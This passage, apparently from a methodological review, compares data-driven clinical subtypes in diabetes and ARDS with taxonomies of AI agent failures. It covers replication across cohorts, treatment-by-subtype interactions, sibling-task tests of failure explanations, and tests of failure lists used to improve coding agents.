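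If people fell into separate groups and only the group affected the outcome, a group label would predict the outcome as well as the exact measurements do. The exact measurements predicted these diabetes outcomes better, which suggests that people don't fall into separate groups or that differences within a group also affect the outcome.

Supporters of the subtypes reply that labels can add to the measurements without replacing them. Li, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups*, followed 9,199 people in the Netherlands and Scotland, half of them for more than 11 years. Models using the measurements fitted the data better than models using the labels for almost every outcome, but adding the labels improved the models of BMI, HbA1c, blood pressure, kidney function and treatment in both cohorts.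 A label may capture combinations of measurements that a simple model misses, for example if a high BMI matters more in younger people. A model that included such combinations directly might improve just as much without the labels.

Li and colleagues also argue that the subtypes help researchers understand the causes of diabetes. They cite evidence that the insulin-resistant subtype is the most genetically distinct and lacks an association with TCF7L2, a gene linked to type 2 diabetes. This is better evidence than a difference in blood sugar, because the clustering did not use genetic data. But if genes influence insulin resistance along a continuous scale, people at one end will also differ genetically from the rest.

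Membership also changes over time. After eight years, 77% of the Scottish insulin-resistant group were still closest to the same centre, but only 8% of the insulin-deficient group were. The insulin-deficient subtype replicated best across cohorts but was the least stable in individual people, probably because treatment lowers the high HbA1c that defines it. The 77% may be too high, because the researchers had no later C-peptide measurements and assumed the values stayed constant.

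### Failure groups shared between AI agents

For AI systems, testing failure subtypes on another agent is the closest equivalent to testing clinical subtypes at another hospital. Using failures on benchmark-derived tasks, Huang and colleagues found shared ProbeAgent groups in 4 of 9 pairs of related agents and 26 of the 181 other pairs.

ProbeAgent pooled the failures of all agents and grouped them once, so this was neither assignment to old groups nor reclustering. It shows that some descriptions cover failures by more than one agent. But the overlap was small:

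- Three of the related pairs used different variants of GPT-5.6 with the same surrounding software. They shared one, two and no groups.
- Six pairs used Claude Sonnet 5 with different software. They shared two groups, one group and, in four pairs, none.
- Across all agents, only 27 of the 565 groups contained failures from more than one agent, and only five contained failures from three or more. Most groups could not be shared because they contained a single failure.

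The higher rate among related pairs may have other causes. Their searches all began with the same four tasks, while the wider collection covered different tasks for different agents. Time limits also contributed. Sonnet 5 ran out of time on 46% of its attempts with the Terminus 2 software, compared with 12 to 13% with the other software. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, the number of shared groups fell from two to one in one software pair and from one to none in another. Since the same agents appear in several pairs, an ordinary significance test would also overstate the evidence.

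The GPT-5.6 pairs provide little evidence about whether failure modes persist from one generation of models to the next. The drop from 35 groups for GLM-5 to 6 for GLM-5.2 seems more relevant, but ProbeAgent had collected 72 failures from GLM-5 and only 11 from GLM-5.2, and fewer failures can form fewer groups. When both models attempted the same tasks, their failure rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.45), but with only 18 trials for each model, the test could have missed even a large difference.

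### What a full replication of failure groups would require

Assigning new cases to existing subtypes is the easier test for AI failures too. Barke and colleagues applied their nine fixed labels to runs from other datasets, and Huang and colleagues assigned withheld failures to finished subtype descriptions. ProbeAgent withheld every fourth failure in its collection, so these came from the same agents, and often the same tasks, as the rest.

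For a full replication, researchers would collect failures twice and run the whole procedure separately on each collection, including the explanations, the thresholds and the choice of the number of groups. They would then use the first collection's descriptions to assign the second collection's failures to groups, and compare the result with the second collection's own groups, as Masoero and colleagues do. The score should count failures that match no description, because otherwise a taxonomy could score well by covering only the easiest cases.

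Several comparisons would be needed to explain a low score.

| Comparison | What low agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same failures, grouped twice | The procedure itself is inconsistent |
| Two random halves of one agent's tasks | The groups depend on which tasks the sample includes |
| Two models on the same tasks with the same software | The models fail in different ways |
| The same agent on tasks from different months | Users' requests or outside services have changed |

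The first two provide the baseline that the comparison of AdaMAST's taxonomies lacked: how much the groups differ when the agent has not changed.

A real failure mode can also disappear because the developer fixed it. Researchers could check this by running the old version on new tasks. If the group reappears in the old version but not in the new one, the failure mode was probably real and the update removed it. If it does not reappear in the old version either, the original group may have been a chance result of the first sample. This check requires access to the old model and, for an agent that browses the web or uses other services, a way to recreate its environment.

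The collections would also have to be much larger than ProbeAgent's, whose 1,244 failures average about 57 per agent. A failure mode that causes 1% of an agent's failures would appear, on average, less than once among 57 failures. With 1,000 failures in each collection, it would appear about ten times in each, which might be enough to form a group in both.

### Simple rivals for failure groups

Task difficulty and run length are the obvious equivalents of age and kidney function. An analyst can measure both without having a language model explain anything. Difficulty is the share of other agents that fail the same task, and length is the number of steps or tokens in the trace.

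Huang and colleagues' data suggest that both could be strong alternatives to the subtypes. In a trial of 20 test environments, every tested agent failed in ten of them. Across 13 models running in Terminus 2, those that read more tokens per run tended to fail more often (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.08). Long runs may cause failures, or agents may run for longer when a task is going badly.

To compare the groups with these scores, researchers would need an outcome that was not used to form the groups, such as whether the agent succeeds on a second attempt or how long an engineer takes to repair the fault. They could train three models on older failures, one using difficulty and length, one using the group labels, and one using both, and test them on newer failures. If adding the labels to difficulty and length did not improve the predictions, the groups might mostly separate hard tasks from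 easy ones and long runs from short ones.

Predicting the result of a second attempt would still be an incomplete test, because task difficulty alone may predict it well, and an engineer can't learn from difficulty what to change. An agent that never writes its report and one that writes it to the wrong folder could fail equally hard tasks after equally long runs, yet need different repairs. Failure groups should have the greatest advantage over simpler scores in predicting which of several repairs works.

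## Testing subtypes by changing something

Dividing patients into groups can be useful even when no gap separates the groups. Suppose severity varies smoothly, and a drug saves lives in severe cases but does more harm than good in mild ones. Doctors should treat severe and mild cases differently, although a test for gaps would correctly find only one group. Conversely, two clusters may be stable, well separated and present in every hospital, but if the same treatment works equally well in both, doctors don't need the distinction to choose a treatment.

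How cases respond to an intervention is therefore stronger evidence for a useful subtype than how similar they are. Medical researchers can look for different responses in randomised trials, and AI researchers can change the task or the agent and run the agent again.

### When a treatment works differently in two groups

Patients in two subtypes can have very different death rates and still respond identically to a drug. To compare their responses, researchers look for a subgroup-by-treatment interaction, which is the difference between the treatment's effects in the two groups. In this invented trial, each subtype has 400 patients, half of whom receive the treatment:

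| | Died without treatment | Died with treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtype A | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Subtype B | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
| Everyone | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The trial as a whole shows no effect, but the interaction is −8 − 8 = −16 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.5 points (p ≈ 0.01). Neither subtype's own effect is significant (p = 0.06 for A and 0.11 for B), so researchers should test the interaction directly instead of checking which subtype has a significant result.

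Severity alone can produce some interactions. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in both groups, it lowers mortality from 20% to 16% in A and from 50% to 40% in B. The benefit is larger in B only because more of those patients would have died. A treatment that harms one group and helps the other is harder to explain by severity alone.

Interactions are also hard to detect. In the example, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction takes roughly four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

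### Two subtypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome

The best-studied medical example is acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden lung failure in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. Its many causes include pneumonia, sepsis and serious injury. *Subphenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Calfee, Delucchi and Parsons, 2014) applied latent class analysis to patients from two randomised trials, ARMA and ALVEOLI, and found two subtypes. Hyperinflammatory patients had higher blood levels of inflammatory signals such as interleukin-6 than hypoinflammatory patients, and more of them needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

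Petrick, Mirus and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, give the share of each subtype who died within 90 days:

| Trial | Hypoinflammatory | Hyperinflammatory |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 23% | 44% |
| ALVEOLI | 19% | 51% |

Researchers later found the same two subtypes in three more randomised trials. Trials often exclude patients with other serious illnesses, so Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021) looked for the subtypes in ordinary intensive-care patients, 624 in Nashville and 335 in San Francisco (*Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*). They analysed each cohort from scratch and compared different numbers of classes. Two classes fitted best in both cohorts. The hyperinflammatory class contained 27% of the Nashville patients and 37% of the San Francisco patients.

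They also applied two short formulas from the earlier trials, one using three blood measurements and the other adding whether the patient was receiving drugs to raise blood pressure. The formulas identified the new hyperinflammatory classes with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. The ARDS subtypes therefore passed the reclustering test that the four sepsis subtypes largely failed in Europe.

The critique *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* argues that the 2014 findings were neither specific to ARDS nor new, because sicker patients are known to die more often. Shao, Bai and colleagues (2026) support the first point in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, where they report that the same subtypes occur in ventilated patients without ARDS.

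Severity doesn't explain every difference between the subtypes. In Nashville, the two subtypes had similar oxygen levels and were equally likely to need a ventilator. In San Francisco, hyperinflammatory patients had more of one tissue-digesting enzyme, MMP-8, but less of another, MMP-9, and the classification had used neither. Still, hyperinflammatory patients had higher APACHE severity scores in both cohorts, so a difference in mortality could not show whether the subtypes differed in more than severity.

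### Different responses in trials that found no benefit

In three ARDS trials that showed no overall benefit, responses appeared to differ by subtype. One of them, ALVEOLI, compared high and low positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. *ARDS Subphenotypes* reports that high PEEP was associated with higher 90-day mortality than low PEEP among hypoinflammatory patients (24% vs. 16%), but lower mortality among hyperinflammatory patients (42% vs. 51%). *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* gives 40% instead of 42%, and reports a p-value of 0.049 for the interaction between PEEP level and subtype.

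The researchers defined the subtypes using measurements from before treatment, so randomisation still provides a fair comparison within each subtype. But they planned the analysis after the trial had ended (post hoc), which can let analysts try several subgroups, treatments and outcomes. If analysts test five independent interactions at the usual 5% level and none is real, they still have a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result. Even a small correction for multiple testing would raise a p-value of 0.049 above 5%.

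The statin trials show why one positive result is not enough. Simvastatin had no overall benefit in HARP-2, but Calfee, Delucchi and Sinha (2018) reanalysed the trial in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin* and found better survival among hyperinflammatory patients who received the drug. *Effect of total cholesterol and statin therapy on mortality in ARDS patients* notes that rosuvastatin, another statin, did not help hyperinflammatory patients in the SAILS trial. The two drugs may act differently, or the simvastatin result may be partly due to chance.

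The third trial, FACTT, compared giving patients more fluid with giving them less, and reviews disagree about which strategy benefited each subtype. According to two reviews, restricting fluid was associated with fewer deaths in hypoinflammatory patients (18% compared with 26%) and more in hyperinflammatory patients (50% compared with 40%). *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports the opposite. A doctor who relied on the wrong version would choose the strategy with higher mortality for each subtype.

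If treatment effects also differ between a second set of subtypes, this adds less support when the trials are the same ones used for the first set. *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes three groups based on routine hospital measurements. Treatment effects differed between these groups in ALVEOLI and FACTT, but not strongly in SAILS. Researchers had already used ALVEOLI and FACTT for the inflammatory subtypes, so any chance imbalance in those trials could have affected both analyses.

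### Identifying subtypes at the bedside

A new trial could avoid most of these problems by fixing the subtypes and the main comparison in advance, then randomising patients within each subtype. Doctors would need to identify each patient's subtype within hours, but the full model used many measurements, including blood markers that hospitals don't routinely test. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2020) therefore developed algorithms that use fewer measurements, in *Development and Validation of Parsimonious Algorithms to Classify ARDS Phenotypes*. Petrick and colleagues describe later models that use only routine clinical data.

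Classification errors would make a real interaction harder to detect. The two short formulas tested in Nashville agreed with the full analysis for 86% and 88% of patients. If 12% of the patients in each labelled group belonged to the other, a 16-point interaction would shrink to about 12 points, and a trial would need roughly 70% more patients to detect it.

A patient's group can also depend on the method and timing of the classification. Petrick and colleagues describe a study that applied both latent class analysis and cluster analysis to the same patients. Each method found two groups with different mortality, but the two methods' groups did not fully overlap. In another study, which grouped COVID-19 patients by routine data, about 30% changed groups between the first and third days of intensive care. A treatment assigned on the first day could therefore be wrong for some patients by the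 third.

The PHIND study was designed to evaluate a rapid blood test for the inflammatory subtypes. PANTHER, an adaptive trial in patients with severe breathing failure, was designed to take subtype into account when testing treatments, including simvastatin. As of October 2026, however, Shao and colleagues considered the evidence insufficient for any general rule about prescribing by subtype, and said randomised trials must come before routine use.

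### How ProbeAgent tests an explanation

ProbeAgent, which works on benchmark-derived tasks, tests some of its explanations by experiment. Each explanation includes a trigger, the condition under which the agent made its error. Huang and colleagues build new tasks, called siblings, that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, data, tools or output format. For example, if an agent analysed a CSV file but never saved its report, a sibling could require it to save the result of a database query.

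A faulty sibling task could make a capable agent fail, so ProbeAgent first checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model session then reviews the task for problems such as missing instructions and shortcuts. ProbeAgent applies these checks to all its new tasks, and they rejected 987 candidates in 1,451 rounds of construction. A manual review of 20 accepted tasks still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

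The same agent then attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether it repeated the original error. Failing for a different reason does not count. If the error occurs in any attempt on sibling j, then yⱼ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With m siblings, the recurrence rate is

(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ) / m.

Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out:

| Outcome | Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Explanations |
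|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | At least 3 | At least two-thirds | 20 |
| Weak | At least 3 | Some, but under two-thirds | 26 |
| Specific to the original task | At least 3 | None | 48 |
| Too few tests | Fewer than 3 | Any number | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, 21% met the criterion for recurrence, and 51% described an error that did not appear in any sibling.

An error that doesn't recur may still be real. ProbeAgent's searches include three attempts at each task. If an agent makes a certain error in 10% of attempts, the error has a 39% chance of not appearing in any of the nine attempts on three siblings (0.9⁹), and an 18% chance of meeting the criterion. If the agent makes the error in 30% of attempts, the chance of meeting the criterion is 73%. The 48 explanations could therefore include correct explanations of rare errors, as well as wrong explanations and ones whose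 siblings didn't reproduce the trigger.

A recurring error also doesn't confirm the trigger. An agent that often fails to save files may do so on all three siblings, even if the condition named in the explanation has nothing to do with it. To test the trigger, researchers would need matching tasks without that condition. If the agent made the error equally often on those, the explanation would have the wrong trigger.

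### What this means for groups of failures

Of ProbeAgent's 565 groups, 404 have no experimental support because no sibling test is linked to them, so their model-written descriptions are still hypotheses. Only 33 groups have evidence that meets the criterion for recurrence, and these are the best candidates for an engineer to investigate first.

If the 119 tested explanations were typical, about half of the untested ones would also describe errors that appear in fewer than three siblings. The tested ones may not be typical, because ProbeAgent didn't choose them at random. It schedules sibling tests when it detects a new kind of failure.

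One tested task can also provide evidence for several groups, because its runs may contain different errors. In four groups, tests of different members gave conflicting results. An engineer should therefore check which failures in a group were tested before assuming a positive result applies to all of them.

Sibling tests also leave the agent unchanged. ProbeAgent does not give the agent the correction named in the explanation and check whether it then succeeds, so the tests provide evidence that an error recurs but not that two groups need different repairs.

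### Giving agents a list of their failures

AdaMAST comes closer to testing a repair, because its failure codes go into the agent's instructions. Cemri and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a benchmark of 50 software repair tasks, using GPT-5 in SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit code. In three of the four versions, the agent had to stop and review its work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting.

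| What the agent used for its reviews | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No reviews | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| The fixed MAST list | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| AdaMAST's list for this agent | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The improvement from 50% to 70% combines three changes. Adding reviews accounts for five more tasks, using a list of failures for another four, and replacing the general list with AdaMAST's adapted list for only one. Each version was run once on the 50 tasks, so a difference of one task is no evidence that the adapted list works better.

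Even the five-task advantage over free-text reflection is uncertain. If AdaMAST solved every task that free-text reflection solved and five more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. Any task that only free-text reflection solved would raise the p-value.

AdaMAST also had an advantage over MAST because Cemri and colleagues derived AdaMAST's list from SWE-agent's runs on the same benchmark. The list could therefore contain lessons that help with these 50 tasks but not with others. It would be fairer to derive the list from one set of tasks and test it on another.

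In a second test, the researchers ran Claude Code, another coding agent, three times on the same 50 tasks. It solved 64.0% of tasks without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST. AdaMAST beat no list by 10, 8 and 2 points in the three rounds. This is better evidence that a list helps, but AdaMAST led MAST by only five successes in 150 attempts.

Changes in individual kinds of failure are more informative about the groups. According to a later classification of the SWE-agent runs, the code for unwanted changes left in the final patch applied to 13 unsolved tasks without reviews and to none with AdaMAST's list. The code for superficial testing applied to 12 without reviews and 14 with the list. The list may have eliminated one failure mode without reducing the other, but the agent received all the codes at once, so the comparison cannot show that naming the first failure removed it.

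### Does the content of the list matter?

Cemri and colleagues also used failure codes to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For one agent, choosing an attempt at random gave 61.8% accuracy, and using AdaMAST's codes gave 73.0%. Codes from an unrelated domain, derived from agents solving mathematics olympiad problems, gave 74.2%, so the improvement is not strong support for AdaMAST's codes.

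For the same agent, the first five of the benchmark's own 44 codes also gave 73.0%. The selection method uses the codes together with general signs of trouble, such as error messages, and learns which signals to rely on. These general signs probably account for much of the improvement, as Cemri and colleagues acknowledge.

In another experiment, AdaMAST's diagnoses guided an automated search for better agent designs. On 655 olympiad problems that the search had not used, the resulting agent scored 91.9%, compared with 89.5% for a search guided by MAST and 87.9% for one guided by free-text criticism. The test set is large enough to make each agent's score fairly precise, but each search was run only once, and another run might have found a better or worse design. The search guided by free-text criticism also stopped after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's continued for 97.

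In a search on 40 science questions, the average score was 37.8% when the matching list guided the search, compared with 33.3% and 35.6% for two lists from other subjects. The larger gap amounts to less than two questions. Scores on two benchmarks were 3.3 and 1.7 points higher when the codes were organised into three categories instead of a flat list, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

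These experiments compare one list with another, or with feedback without a list. To measure the value of grouping, researchers would also need to give an agent the same failure explanations, in the same amount of text, without merging them into codes.

### Collecting data where robots fail

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* describes two proof-of-concept uses of its groups of robot failures. The first involved a robot moving through a simulated office, where its collisions had fallen into groups such as featureless walls and thin objects. The researchers used these groups to identify risky parts of the office, collected 40,000 extra training samples there and retrained the robot. For comparison, they retrained it with the same number of samples collected evenly throughout the office.

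| Version of the robot | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 46% |
| Extra data collected evenly | 34% |
| Extra data chosen using the failure groups | 18% |

Both versions received the same amount of data, so the extra 16-point reduction came from where the researchers collected it, unless it was due to chance. The result supports collecting data in places where the robot fails, but it doesn't show that the groups were necessary. It would be simpler to collect samples near each recorded collision, without explaining or grouping the collisions. If that also lowered the failure rate to 18%, the grouping would have added nothing. If the groups did better, it might be because the researchers could use them to find walls and objects that the robot had not yet hit but was likely to.

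The second use was monitoring, in which a model predicted from recordings whether a crash or collision would occur, with or without the discovered failure modes in its instructions. The study scored these predictions by F1.

| Test data | F1 without the list | F1 with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam videos, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Dashcam videos, another dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Simulated office, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
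| Simulated office, another building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

Warnings also came earlier with the list, by about 0.14 seconds for the dashcam videos and 0.45 seconds in the office. Neither test used logs from a deployed AI system.

The monitoring comparison isolates the effect of the list well, because the researchers changed only that part of the instructions. It doesn't show that the list had to come from failure logs. The discovered driving failures closely resembled the US Department of Transportation's crash types, so the monitor might have improved as much with that existing list. Another useful comparison would be to give the monitor a few individual failure descriptions without any groups.

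### Matching groups with repairs

To find out whether a division between AI failures matters, a developer could look for an interaction directly. The developer would take two groups, write a repair for each, and test both repairs on both groups. One group might contain failures in which an agent kept planning without acting, and the other failures in which it stopped before delivering a file. The first repair could require an action after every plan, and the second could stop the run from ending until the file exists. With invented success rates, the results might be:

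| Failure group | No repair | Require an action | Require the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned without acting | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Stopped before delivering | 15% | 25% | 70% |

In the first group, requiring an action has a success rate 40 percentage points higher than requiring the file, but in the second group its rate is 45 points lower, an interaction of 85 points. If both repairs raised success to 60% in both groups, the developer could use either one for all the failures and ignore the grouping.

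The column without a repair is necessary because some failed runs succeed when repeated with no changes. The developer should also use new tasks, since a repair written after reading particular failures may work only on those. The developer should judge success without using the failure descriptions. A general reminder such as "check your work before finishing" would be a useful third repair, because if it worked as well as the specific ones, the agent could improve without any failure groups.

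Failures from deployment would be harder to test this way, because a simulated user might not respond to the repaired agent as the real user would have.
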